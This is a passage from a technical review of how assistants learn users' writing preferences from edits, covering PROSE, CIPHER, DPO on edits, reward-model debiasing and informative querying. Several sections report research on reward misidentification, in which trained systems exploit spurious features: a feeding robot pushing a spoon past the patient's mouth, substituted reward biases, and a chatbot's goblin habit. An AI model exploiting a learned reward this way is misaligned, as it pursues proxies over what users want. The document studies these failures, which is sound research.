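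The second check uses the user's other texts. PROSE breaks the descriptions from all the rounds into components, such as "use emojis" or "write formally". A language model scores each component against each relevant text the user has written, from −2 if the text strongly contradicts it to +2 if the text strongly confirms it. PROSE deletes any component whose average score is below a threshold, set between 0.25 and 0.75 depending on the model.

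Suppose the user from the client email has also written a long contract letter, a short reminder and a long complaint, all formal. "Keep it short" might score −2, +2 and −2, for an average of −0.67, and PROSE would delete it. "Write formally" would score +2 each time, and PROSE would keep it. This works only because the user's texts vary in length. If they were all short and formal, like the thousand client emails, PROSE would keep both components.

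The check can also keep a trait the user doesn't care about, because it only tests whether the trait is present in the user's texts. And it can delete a real preference that seldom comes up. For example, a preference that is obvious in one text and irrelevant to two others averages 0.67, which would pass at a threshold of 0.5 but fail at 0.75.

Rewriting has a similar weakness, because a wrong description can reproduce the right text. If the model writes formally to clients by default, "keep it short" is enough to produce a short, formal email. In one of the researchers' examples, the user wanted a tweet in the third person with rhetorical questions and words in capitals. Over five rounds, the description's instruction on emojis changed from including them to limiting them, then to using them for emphasis, and finally to using fewer. The description included the questions and capitals from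 the first round but never the third person. "Focus on emotional impact", which the user hadn't asked for, appeared in every round.

### How much each step contributes

The researchers tested PROSE on their own benchmark, PLUME, in which GPT-4o simulated users with unusual preferences such as alliteration or old-fashioned language. The scores below are averaged over four language models and rescaled so that 0 is the score of an assistant given no information about the user and 100 is the score of one given the user's true preferences.

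| What the assistant used | Score for its texts |
|---|---|
| CIPHER, adapted to learn from users' own texts | 40 |
| CIPHER's procedure with PROSE's prompts | 61 |
| PROSE, inferring from the user's text alone | 58 |
| PROSE, also comparing it with one draft | 62 |
| PROSE, revising the description repeatedly against that draft | 70 |
| PROSE without the check against other texts | 71 |
| Full PROSE, with a new draft after every revision | 73 |
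| The user's texts as examples, with no description | 84 |
| Full PROSE plus the user's texts | 88 |

Comparing and rewriting together added 14.8 points, about half of which came from revising the description several times. The check against other texts added only 1.7 points.

The prompts made the biggest difference. PROSE beats CIPHER by 33 points, and running CIPHER's procedure with PROSE's prompts closes about 21 points of that gap. These prompts ask for specific preferences and tell the model to consider "distinct quirks" as well as broad tendencies and not to dilute existing preferences. They also include the article or notes. Because so much changed at once, we can't tell how much harm "generic" and "widely used" did on their own, but the result does show that the wording of the question matters more than one might expect. Performance also fell by 11% when the researchers sorted the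 components by length instead of keeping the model's order.

The second check improved scores only slightly, but it did remove components that were clearly accidents of one text, such as "include personal details about characters". Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues explain that such components seldom affected the scores, because the assistant ignored them or would have followed them anyway. A false preference that is harmless in one kind of email may still cause trouble in another. This experiment could not have detected that, because every test text was of the same kind as the texts PROSE had learned from.

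The descriptions improved much less than the texts. GPT-4o rated their similarity to the true preferences from 0 to 4, and the average was 1.44 for CIPHER with k = 1 and 1.49 for full PROSE. For emails, PROSE's descriptions were slightly worse than CIPHER's. Stronger models did better. With GPT-4o as the assistant, the rating for summaries rose from 1.23 to 1.98. Even at 1.98, a lot was wrong or missing, and PROSE's texts were much better than its descriptions of the user's preferences.

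### Descriptions or examples

Supplying the user's own texts as examples scored 84, clearly better than full PROSE, which raises the question of why the assistant should describe the user's preferences at all. But the advantage depended on the model. With GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models, PROSE matched the examples or did marginally better.

Examples worked best for structure, such as writing in the form of a tweet, which the models tended to describe by listing features like hashtags and emojis. Descriptions worked better for tone, such as being sharply critical. Using both worked better than using either alone. In a comparison with 16 people, texts written with both won 69% of the time against examples alone and 92% against CIPHER.

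Examples taken from edits may be less useful than texts written from scratch. Gao and colleagues found that putting past edits in the prompt helped with summaries but did nothing for emails. The prompt with past edits asked for "an email", while CIPHER's asked for "a short email", which may be part of the reason. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues reran the summary test, examples made almost no difference, while PROSE helped a great deal. The two benchmarks also use different preferences, so the comparison is only suggestive.

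Raw examples have one advantage for a learner worried about misattribution, because they don't commit the assistant to a reason. They keep the short length and the formal tone together and leave the reason open. But when a new task separates those traits, the model still has to decide which to copy, and nobody can see or correct that decision. Examples also make prompts long. When the assistant is writing, PROSE needs about a tenth as many prompt tokens, although learning the description takes roughly six times as many as a single inference would.

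### Letting the user correct the description

*Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (2026) builds a structured style profile from an author's writing, then has a model repeatedly score its own draft against four of the author's texts and revise it. The loop resembles PROSE's, but it improves the draft rather than the description. The prompt also forbids changes to factual content, which keeps style and fact apart when the assistant writes but doesn't help to tell them apart when a user edits.

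Because people can read a description, other systems let them respond to it. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed participants what the model had inferred about them and let them change it. These changes made the model's predictions of their other choices more accurate in both experiments, one on moral dilemmas and one on films. *Promptile* (2026) suggests fragments of a user's earlier prompts for reuse and records whether the user accepts, rejects, replaces or rewrites each one. If the user often removes a fragment in some situation, the system gives it lower priority in similar ones. An edit to a stated preference is much less ambiguous than an edit to an email, because the user is directly correcting what the system has learned.

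*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of editing in an assistant that organises university seminars. The assistant writes to speakers, follows up and fills the dates. When the user edits a plan or an email, it turns the change into a written policy or an email template that the user can inspect. If a speaker requests something that no policy covers, such as giving the talk over Zoom, the assistant stops and asks the user. The answer "Zoom is allowed" then becomes a policy for later speakers, though the user might have meant to allow it only for this one.

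Ten people used the system on two days to schedule simulated speakers. Their average rating of the effort fell from 3.2 to 1.9 out of 7 (p = 0.054), and one said they had edited less because the assistant had picked up their style. The study had no comparison group, so practice may explain some of this. Two organisers also used the system for three real events. Both valued being able to see and edit the policies, but they had to keep adjusting them because "real life is super complex".

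Long and colleagues also measured how well the system retrieved the policies that users had approved for a situation. The F1 score was 0.70 when the system searched with a summary of the task's progress, and at most 0.27 when it searched with raw details about speakers or time slots. A similar change may help CIPHER with emails, since matching on a summary such as "report to a superior" would probably work better than matching on the full text of the notes.

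Users find it harder to correct the memory as it grows. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested 12 models that write from user profiles and found that 35% to 49% of their personalised claims went beyond the evidence. In a smaller test over several rounds, nine of the models added inferred attributes at a steady rate, typically 5 to 15 per round. At ten per round, a user would have 200 to review after 20 rounds. Asking the models how reliable they are wouldn't help much, because those that reported less overinference tended to show more of it. The study tested profiles, not edits, but the eleven preferences inferred from one shortened summary suggest that inferring preferences from edits has the same problem.

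### Assistants that people use now

Several email products learn a user's style, and some of their makers say the products learn it from edits. Fyxer, which makes an email assistant, says the assistant learns a user's tone by observing how they edit its drafts. Its advice is "Tweak, don't delete", meaning that users should edit lightly rather than start again, and it recommends replying to at least five drafts in one sitting. Superhuman, which makes an email program, also tells users to edit a draft that isn't quite right so that the software learns their preferences faster.

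Light edits are easier to interpret because fewer things change at once. But a user who edits lightly for this reason keeps more of the assistant's wording than they otherwise would, which makes a draft that should have been thrown away look nearly acceptable. Five replies edited in one sitting may also reflect the same mood, deadline or group of recipients, so they can be weaker evidence of the user's preferences than five edited in different weeks.

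Other products learn from finished emails. Opally's *Learning* page describes a feature that monitors the sent folder, extracts rules about the user's style and applies them to future drafts. According to Google's *Improvements to Help me write in Gmail* (2026), Gmail can match the tone and style of the user's past emails. Superhuman learns formality, greetings, sign-offs and length from sent emails, and can adjust the tone to the recipient.

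Emails that the user wrote alone are good evidence, for the same reasons that PROSE uses such texts. But when someone uses an assistant, their sent folder contains more and more text that the assistant drafted. A system that reads only the sent emails can mistake a phrase the user never bothered to delete for part of their style. If the system also keeps the drafts, it can trace the phrase to the assistant.

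Some companies ask users to describe their preferences themselves. Microsoft's *Ask Copilot to make email drafts sound like you* advises people who keep asking for the same changes to work out what is typical of their writing and enter it in the settings. Superhuman's *Auto Reminders & Auto Drafts* page gives "always use lowercase" and "avoid scheduling on Wednesdays" as examples of preferences that users can enter. This avoids guessing at causes, provided that people know their own habits and write them down. It doesn't settle when a preference applies, since a user who enters "always use lowercase" presumably isn't thinking of letters of condolence.

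## Training a model on edits

A system can train the language model on the edits instead of storing a lesson in words. Training changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. (Many people call these numbers weights, but in this report a weight is how much a user cares about a feature.) The model can then pick up traits that are hard to describe, but nobody can read what it has learned.

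### Three signals in one edit

Misra and colleagues point out that one edit contains three kinds of training signal, which researchers usually study separately. The edited version is a text to imitate. The draft and the edited version form a comparison in which the edited version is preferred. The edit distance is a number to minimize, which measures how far the draft fell short.

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model writes y in context x, and π₀ for the model before training. With n edits, imitation looks for the model that maximises

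(1/n) Σ log π(y′ᵢ | xᵢ)

In words, the model should make the edited versions as probable as possible. The drafts play no part.

For comparisons, Misra and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of answers. It maximises

(1/n) Σ log σ(τ·[log(π(y′ᵢ | xᵢ)/π₀(y′ᵢ | xᵢ)) − log(π(yᵢ | xᵢ)/π₀(yᵢ | xᵢ))])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Each logarithm inside the brackets measures how much more probable training has made a text, so the model should gain more on the edited version than on the draft. A larger τ keeps the model closer to where it started.

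Learning from the cost takes two steps. The system first fits a function f that predicts the edit distance c from the context and the draft, by minimising Σ (f(xᵢ, yᵢ) − cᵢ)². It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes drafts and adjusts to their scores, to minimise the average of

f̄(x, y) + τ·log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x))

The second term penalises the model for moving away from π₀. f̄ is a pessimistic version of f. It gives this draft the highest cost predicted by any of the cost functions that fit the edits about equally well. This stops the model from exploiting a falsely low prediction for a kind of draft that no user has edited. Computing f̄ is impractical in most cases, so Misra and colleagues analysed this method but didn't run it.

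### What links edits to comparisons

Treating edits as comparisons requires an assumption about users. Write q(y′ | x, y) for the probability that the user turns y into y′, and π* for the ideal model, which strikes the best balance between low editing costs and staying close to π₀. Misra and colleagues assume that

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

Under the balance equation, if the ideal model would write a short email four times as often as a long one, the user should shorten the long email four times as often as they lengthen the short one.

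The noisily rational model follows from this. If one of two texts is the draft and the other is the edited version, the probability that y′ is the edited version is

1 / (1 + exp(−[c(x, y) − c(x, y′)]/τ))

where c(x, y) is the average amount of editing that y needs. The reward for a text is therefore minus its editing cost, and 1/τ takes the place of β.

The assumption ignores how much effort each edit takes. Suppose a user likes the long and short versions equally, but trims one long draft in ten out of habit and lengthens only one short draft in a hundred, because writing takes longer than deleting. The balance equation then implies that the ideal model would write the short version ten times as often. If the user only cuts, it implies that the ideal model would never write the long version. A learner that relies on this equation will infer a preference for short text from cuts that people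 made because cutting was easy.

### When each signal works best

Misra and colleagues prove a bound for each method. The bound for imitation depends on γ, the lowest probability with which the user turns a draft into the best possible response. One round of editing shrinks the distance between the model's outputs and the ideal model's by at least a factor of 1 − γ. Imitation learns to write like the edited versions, so it inherits whatever distance remains. Its shortfall is at most

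ε + (a constant)·(1 − γ)·D

where D is the average distance between the original model and the ideal one. More edits reduce ε, but they don't affect the second term. If γ is 0.9, at most a tenth of the original distance remains, and if γ is 0.1, up to nine tenths can remain. Imitation therefore works best when users fix nearly everything or the drafts were already good.

A client email has thousands of equally good wordings and the user writes only one, so in practice γ must be tiny. This makes the bound more useful for its direction than for its size.

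The bound for comparisons has no such remainder, so with enough edits the shortfall can become as small as one likes, even if each edit fixes only a little. But the number of edits needed grows with a coverage constant, which is large when the trained model writes texts unlike any in the data. Learning from the editing cost doesn't need the balance equation. It works best when the original model already writes good responses fairly often and the cost depends on the draft in a simple way.

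### Users who fix everything and users who fix a part

Misra and colleagues tested the first two methods on summaries and emails adapted from CIPHER's test tasks. A language model played two kinds of user, both of whom would be happy with the same final text. The strong user edited each draft to satisfy every hidden preference for that kind of text. The weak user edited for only a random subset of those preferences each time, such as "second person narrative" and "brief".

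The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails. They then measured how much editing its drafts needed over 200 rounds, always with the strong user. They also tried two ways of combining the signals. One adds the imitation objective to the comparison objective and trains a single model. The other trains several models and chooses between them while in use, picking the one with the lowest

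C/N − α√(log t / N)

Here C is the total editing that a model's drafts have needed so far, N is the number of times the system has used that model, and t is the round. The second term gives rarely used models another chance.

The table shows the edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better. The last column gives the largest gap between each method and the best method in any of the four settings.

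| Method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Comparison (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Both objectives in one model | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.161 |
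| Choosing between models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.159 |

Imitating the strong user's summaries nearly halved the editing, while imitating the weak user's barely reduced it. To see why, suppose every draft contains a joke, an exclamation mark and a chatty closing. The user dislikes all three but removes only one from each draft, chosen at random. Each fault then survives in two thirds of the edited versions, and a model that imitates those versions perfectly will reproduce it at the same rate. Training on more edits would only bring the model closer to that rate.

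Comparisons handle this case better. Edits remove the joke in a third of the pairs and never add it, so the evidence is always against it. The faults that survive editing are in both texts and largely cancel out. The amount of editing is less informative, because a draft with three faults needs no more editing than a draft with one.

Assuming that users choose which faults to fix at random is optimistic, though. If a user never removes the chatty closing, it stays in both versions, so the edit gives the model no signal to avoid it.

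The results only partly support the theory. Comparisons beat imitation on the weak user's summaries, but imitation's score varied by 0.19 between runs, more than the gap between the methods. When a different language model played the user in the test, imitation did slightly better (0.77 against 0.78). For emails, comparisons did better in every case. On the strong user's summaries, DPO did worse than no training. Models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, although the researchers cut off the repetitions before scoring.

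DPO rewards only the difference in probability between the two texts, so a model can do well on this objective while making both less probable, as long as the draft's probability falls more. Adding the imitation objective keeps the edited version probable, which may be why the combination did so much better on summaries. Both combined methods had a far better worst case than either signal alone, but the difference between 0.159 and 0.161 is negligible.

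Even the combined model made scope errors. When asked to summarise a text on drug development, it wrote questions and answers, although the user wanted foreshadowing and emojis there. It wrote ordinary prose for an article about two ministers, where the user did want questions and answers.

Real edits also provide some evidence. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained models to judge writing, using 1,000 machine-written paragraphs that experts had edited. The models learned from comparisons of the paragraphs before and after editing and from the experts' quality scores. The best model agreed with 74% of the judgments in a benchmark of writing quality, on which leading general-purpose models of the time barely beat chance. Nine experienced writers shared its preferences 66% of the time. But these experts are closer to the strong user than to someone editing in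 a hurry. The models also learned what experts generally consider good writing, which is easier to learn than one person's taste.

### How incidental changes enter the model

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, one training step on a comparison changes the weights in proportion to

(1 − p)·[φ(x, y′) − φ(x, y)]

where p is the probability that the learner already gave to the user's choice. Apart from the factor 1 − p, this is the rule that credits every change. A neural network can also credit properties that nobody thought to measure. Training on the client email would make short and formal emails more probable together. It would also make the model less likely to mention shipping dates, since the edited version has none.

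Tien, He and colleagues studied the problem in simulated robots before it became a major topic for language models (*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, 2022). They trained neural networks to learn rewards from 52,326 comparisons per task, then trained robots to maximise those rewards.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
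|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the examples for the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The network learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction instead of bringing it close to the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The learned reward for this behaviour was 277, compared with 124 for a robot that fed the patient properly. The true rewards were −27 and 129.

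Tien and colleagues identified three things that make such errors worse:

- **Irrelevant features.** The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin, because high speed had a slight correlation with reward in the data. The more irrelevant features the network could see, the worse the robot did. Removing them didn't help in the feeding task, where the network had misread a relevant feature.
- **Noisy labels.** The researchers simulated people who chose noisily, made mistakes in 10% of their answers, gave less weight to the early part of a motion, or skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor. Accuracy on new comparisons stayed high while the robots' performance plunged.
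- **Partial observation.** When the network could not see the food, the feeding robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food.

All three problems occur with edits. Some style features change by accident and are irrelevant to what the user wants, hurried editing adds noise, and the shipping date affects the edits but is missing from the model's data. High accuracy on held-out edits would not reveal these problems. They appear when training for higher reward leads the model to write texts unlike any that the user has edited.

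*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) builds small tasks around such correlations. In one, an agent crosses a grid carrying a glass of water that ripples as the agent moves. The successful examples end with the agent standing still at the goal, so a model trained on them may learn to reward still water instead of reaching the goal. The paper's remedy, IMPEC, selects the attempts whose ranking would be most informative about the reward. A person places each one in a single ordered list, which gives a comparison between it and every attempt already there.

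With the same number of questions, IMPEC raised the average return in the simplest water task from 12.9 to 18.1, and from 8.7 to 17.7 when the grid also contained lava. It did best on five of the six tasks, mainly because it pursued the false goal less often. The evidence is modest because each task had only five runs and the answers contained little noise. IMPEC also needs a person to rank attempts, whereas an edit provides only one comparison.

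### Finding what the data reward

An alternative is to examine the comparisons before training on them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, do this without a list of features prepared in advance:

1. They turn both answers in each pair into vectors and subtract one from the other.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each vector with a few active features, learns 32 recurring kinds of difference. About four are active in a typical pair.
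3. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words. A second model checks the description on other pairs.
4. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature affects the choice, after allowing for length.

The second step produces what the researchers call measurable preferences, which are all the ways the answers differ. The last step produces expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict people's choices. For the thousand client emails, the method would show that brevity and formality always vary together, so the user could learn before training that these edits can't distinguish a preference for one from a preference for the other.

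These features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. They also matched people's explanations of their choices 60% of the time, compared with 33% for features inactive in the pair.

In a set of comparisons called Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Hostility to the environment is an unlikely reason, since most of the annotators were politically left of centre or in the centre. The method found only the correlation, so Movva and colleagues looked at the examples to work out the cause, and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to mark down sustainability even when someone asks about it.

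Newer methods also search for such patterns without a predefined list. *UNMASK* (2026) detected the influence of length, formatting and apologetic refusals in a benchmark of human preferences. It found nothing in one of the benchmark's six parts, which could mean that there was no superficial pattern or that the method couldn't express it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examines a trained reward model instead. From 50 pairs of answers, it identified six suspicious tendencies, including a preference for redundant elaboration and prestigious language. Further training against these tendencies made three reward models more robust and largely preserved their general ability.

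### Causal methods for reward models

Other researchers try to prevent the reward model from learning false causes. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, have a language model list the attributes that make an answer good, such as accuracy, and rewrite answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time. They also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so the reward model learns to ignore differences such as length. The method raised average accuracy on a standard test by up to 5.4%, and accuracy on the test's safety questions by up to 13.2%.

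The method requires a list of true causes, though not of false ones. For a general reward model, it is reasonable to assume that length isn't valuable in itself. But a particular user may want brevity for its own sake, and the tied pairs would train the model to ignore it.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts. Only the first part determines the reward. A second network is trained to predict people's choices from the other part, and training removes from that part any information that helps it do so. To test the method, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. When the phrase was equally common in both, an ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy compared with one trained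 on clean data, while theirs lost 1.7.

In that test, roughly a third of the training pairs had the phrase in both answers, in neither, or only in the rejected one, so the data contained evidence that the phrase did not determine the choice. The method assigns whatever predicts the choice to the first part, which for the thousand client emails would include both brevity and formality.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner can recover the true factors even without measuring the false ones, given certain assumptions about how both produce the text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prefer to change the data by deliberately varying one feature at a time.

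### When removing one false cause strengthens another

Suppose a developer knows that a reward model wrongly favours brevity. The obvious repair is to subtract that feature's contribution:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − g·φ(x, y)

where φ is brevity and g is the reward model's reliance on it in some set of test data. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that training may then exploit a correlated feature instead. An assistant that can no longer earn reward by being brief might write ever stiffer emails.

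One experiment used a language model whose reward favoured long answers. A penalty on length cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty neither raised confidence nor lowered accuracy. One likely reason is that caveats take up words, so a penalty on length discourages them.

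Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the problem or goes too far. This holds even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer, because the failure appears only in what the model writes after training on the repaired reward. To check a repair, a developer has to train a model on that reward, or at least use it to select among a model's answers, and then measure several features of the result besides the one they removed. The researchers surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with enough reported information to establish success.

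### Deleting a sentence and undoing a habit

If a user's profile contains "keep it short" by mistake, the user can delete it, and the next draft will no longer follow it. CIPHER may have stored the phrase with dozens of past contexts, but a text search would find the copies. A habit trained into a model has no entry to delete, so somebody has to notice the habit, trace it to its source and decide which data to change.

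OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which finding the cause took months. ChatGPT mentioned goblins 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the company first noticed the pattern that November. The cause became clear only after a further increase in GPT-5.4. "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, produced 2.5% of responses but two thirds of the goblin mentions. In 76% of the datasets the company checked, the reward meant to encourage Nerdy's playful style also gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

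This was a misattribution followed by a scope error. Training applied the reward only under the Nerdy personality, but mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without that personality. Some of the model's answers then became training data for later models, which reinforced the habit. An assistant that learns from lightly edited drafts runs the same risk.

OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it had the habit too. To suppress the habit in that model, the company added an instruction to its coding assistant's prompt.

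*BiasReducer* (2026) divides technical repairs for reward models into retraining, which requires new data, and editing the trained model. Existing editing methods apply a fixed correction for a fault that somebody has already identified. Retraining can work well once the fault is known. Movva and colleagues found that visitors to LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots, often voted against answers that refused harmful requests. Reversing the 1,000 votes in which the refusal feature was strongest raised a reward model's accuracy on safety questions from 9% to 46% (guessing would give 25%), with no measurable loss elsewhere.

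For a single user's edits, the equivalent would be to remove or relabel the misleading ones and retrain from the original model. That is possible only if the system has kept the edits and their contexts, and someone still has to work out which edits were misleading.

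## Asking the user and choosing informative drafts

The thousand client emails support brevity and formality equally well as explanations of the user's edits. The assistant can ask the user which is right, or write a draft that the user would change under only one explanation, rather than wait for an edit that distinguishes them.

### How much a draft can reveal

Suppose the assistant thinks that either brevity or formality caused the edits, that each is equally likely, and writes the next email short but informal. The user will edit this draft with probability 0.1 if they care about brevity and 0.9 if they care about formality. An edit therefore raises the probability of formality from 0.5 to 0.9, and no edit raises the probability of brevity by the same amount.

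Information theory measures this gain in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. The uncertainty, or entropy, of an event with probability p is

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

The expected information from a draft is the assistant's uncertainty about whether the user will edit it, minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the assistant knew the cause:

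I = H(P(edit)) − average of H(P(edit | cause))

For the short, informal draft, the overall probability of an edit is 0.5, so the first term is 1 bit. Given the cause, the probability is 0.1 or 0.9, and the entropy is 0.47 bits in both cases. The draft therefore yields 0.53 bits on average.

| Draft | Chance of an edit if the cause is brevity | Chance of an edit if the cause is formality | Expected information |
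|---|---|---|---|
| Short and informal | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.53 bits |
| Long and formal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 bits |
| Short and formal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Long and informal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The short, formal draft is most likely to please the user, but it gives the assistant no information about whether the user prefers short drafts or formal ones. An assistant that always writes its best guess can therefore go for years without finding out.

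The second term in the formula matters because an unpredictable reaction may not be informative. If the user edited half of all drafts at random, the assistant would be as unsure as possible about whether they would edit the next one, but knowing the cause wouldn't reduce that uncertainty.

These figures assume that the user reads every draft carefully. If the user is too busy half the time to edit anything, the chances of an edit fall to 0.05 and 0.45, and the short, informal draft yields only 0.17 bits.

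Leaving out the true cause does more damage. Suppose the user was reacting to the false shipping date and doesn't mind jokes. They will probably leave a short, informal draft alone if its facts are right. The assistant then becomes 90% sure that the user wants brevity, because it considered only two explanations and both were wrong.

### What a worse draft costs

If an edit takes two minutes, the user spends an average of 12 seconds editing the short, formal draft and a minute editing the short, informal one. Using the informal draft as a test therefore takes an extra 48 seconds of the user's time. Asking "Was that draft too long or too informal?" might take ten seconds, and if the user answers correctly nine times in ten, the answer provides 0.53 bits of information, the same as the test. If they are right only 70% of the time, it provides 0.12 bits, which is still about as much per second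 as the test.

That comparison favours asking, but it treats wrong answers as random. Random mistakes cancel out over several questions, but someone who is sincerely mistaken about their reason will give the same wrong answer every time.

A hurried user may also send an informative draft to the client with the jokes still in it, a risk that editing time doesn't measure. The long, formal draft is just as informative and would cause less embarrassment. The assistant could also show both versions and let the user choose, which takes some time to read but doesn't present a test as the assistant's best work.

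While every email can be both short and formal, the assistant gains little by testing or asking which of the two the user wants. When a letter of complaint can't be both, the user's reaction to whichever version the assistant writes will help show which matters more to them, without a separate test or question.

### Choosing questions by expected information

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) uses the same calculation to choose questions about objectives. It starts from a weakness of inverse reward design. An objective that works shows which outcome its author likes best but little about how the author would rank the others.

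In their example, Alice is designing an agent that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the penalties for price and layovers until the agent picks the best flight on offer, which costs $7. She doesn't notice that she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, and the agent later buys one.

Their method would have asked Alice to choose between two objectives, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but choosing the $8 flight shows that she dislikes flying overnight. The short, informal email also works by having the user react to something other than the best option.

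For a question Q, earlier answers D, a new answer w and a true objective r*, the expected information is

I = H(w | Q, D) − E[H(w | Q, r*)]

Here Q is a small set of objectives from which Alice picks the best. Searching every possible set would take too long, so the method starts with a random objective and repeatedly adds the one that raises the expected information most. In another version, the method fixes most of the weights and asks Alice to set the ones for which her answer would be most informative.

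The researchers tested the method with a simulated user who answered 20 questions. One task was to choose among 100 flights with 20 features each, and the other was to cross a small grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. They then measured regret in 100 new environments.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Small random questions against one choice from all the objectives (ordinary inverse reward design) | Small questions led to lower regret after as few as five, though the full choice was more informative at first |
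| Questions chosen for information against random ones | Chosen questions did substantially better, especially later on |
| Building a question step by step against searching 10,000 random questions | About equally good |

Choosing questions mattered more later on, probably because a random question seldom addresses the little uncertainty that is left.

In a further test, the user's true objective included interactions between features. After well-chosen questions, a learner that assumed there were none was very sure of its answer but still had high regret. The short, informal draft likewise makes a learner confident in the wrong answer when the true cause is a shipping date. In the test, a learner that allowed for interactions did well, even though none of the questions included them.

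The only user was simulated and made mistakes at exactly the rate the learner assumed. The researchers also made what they call an unrealistic assumption, that people answer questions with many options as accurately as questions with few.

### Asking for the reason

A more direct approach is to ask which feature mattered. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two ways for a car to drive and asked which they preferred. They then asked which feature was most responsible for the preference, such as speed or distance from other cars. Their model of the answer is another version of the noisily rational formula:

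P(feature i) ∝ exp(β·wᵢ·|Δφᵢ|)

People tend to name a feature if they care about it and the two options differ on it. In the client email, brevity and formality both changed by 0.6. With β at 5, a user who cares only about formality names formality with probability 0.95, and a user who cares only about brevity names formality with probability 0.05. If the user names formality, the odds that they care about formality rather than brevity rise by a factor of about twenty, whereas the edit alone left those odds unchanged.

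In a pilot study, people also made more reliable comparisons when the car asked for reasons. The estimated β for their choices was 5.65, compared with 1.6 when the car asked only which option they preferred. Thinking about reasons may have helped, but the method also picked pairs that differed in few features, which are easier to compare.

In the main study, ten students answered 20 questions of each kind. They then compared, in ten new situations, the driving the car had learned from each set, and 74% of the time they chose the version that had learned from reasons. The sample is small, and every participant was comfortable with the list of features.

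Basu and colleagues also let people answer "I don't know". In a simulation with one set of true weights, this raised the probability the learner gave to weights close to the true ones from 0.6 to 0.8. But that probability fell to 0.23 when the learner allowed for "I don't know" answers in choosing its questions. The researchers had expected this more realistic model to help, and suspect it works badly with their way of selecting questions.

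A fixed list of features can't reveal a missing cause. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, avoid the list by having a language model guess the reason and ask the person only when it is unsure. In one of their examples, a person guides a robot carrying a can straight across a shirt on the floor but takes it around a drill. The instruction to throw away the can doesn't explain the difference. The system then takes these steps:

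1. It gives GPT-4 descriptions of the two scenes and the information that the person behaved differently in them.
2. GPT-4 lists hidden preferences that could explain this, such as avoiding electronics, and gives each a probability.
3. If the entropy of these probabilities is below 1.0, the robot acts on the most likely preference. Otherwise it asks the person to describe their preference in words.

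The equivalent for text would be a joke that the user deletes from an email to a client but keeps in one to a colleague. The contrast narrows the search for a cause to what differs between the two contexts.

Entropy was higher for personal matters, such as a favourite food, than for common preferences, such as keeping food away from a hot stove (p = 0.005). Twelve people then stated their preferences for six household scenarios, and robots that used these statements did better than robots that relied on GPT-4's best guess. Participants also found describing a preference much less effortful and frustrating than picking the relevant features from a long list (p < 0.001 for both).

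Whether the system asks depends on the language model's own probabilities, so it never asks when the model is confident but wrong. If the model assigned a 90% probability to the explanation that the client email was too long, the entropy would be 0.47 bits, and the system would write shorter emails without asking.

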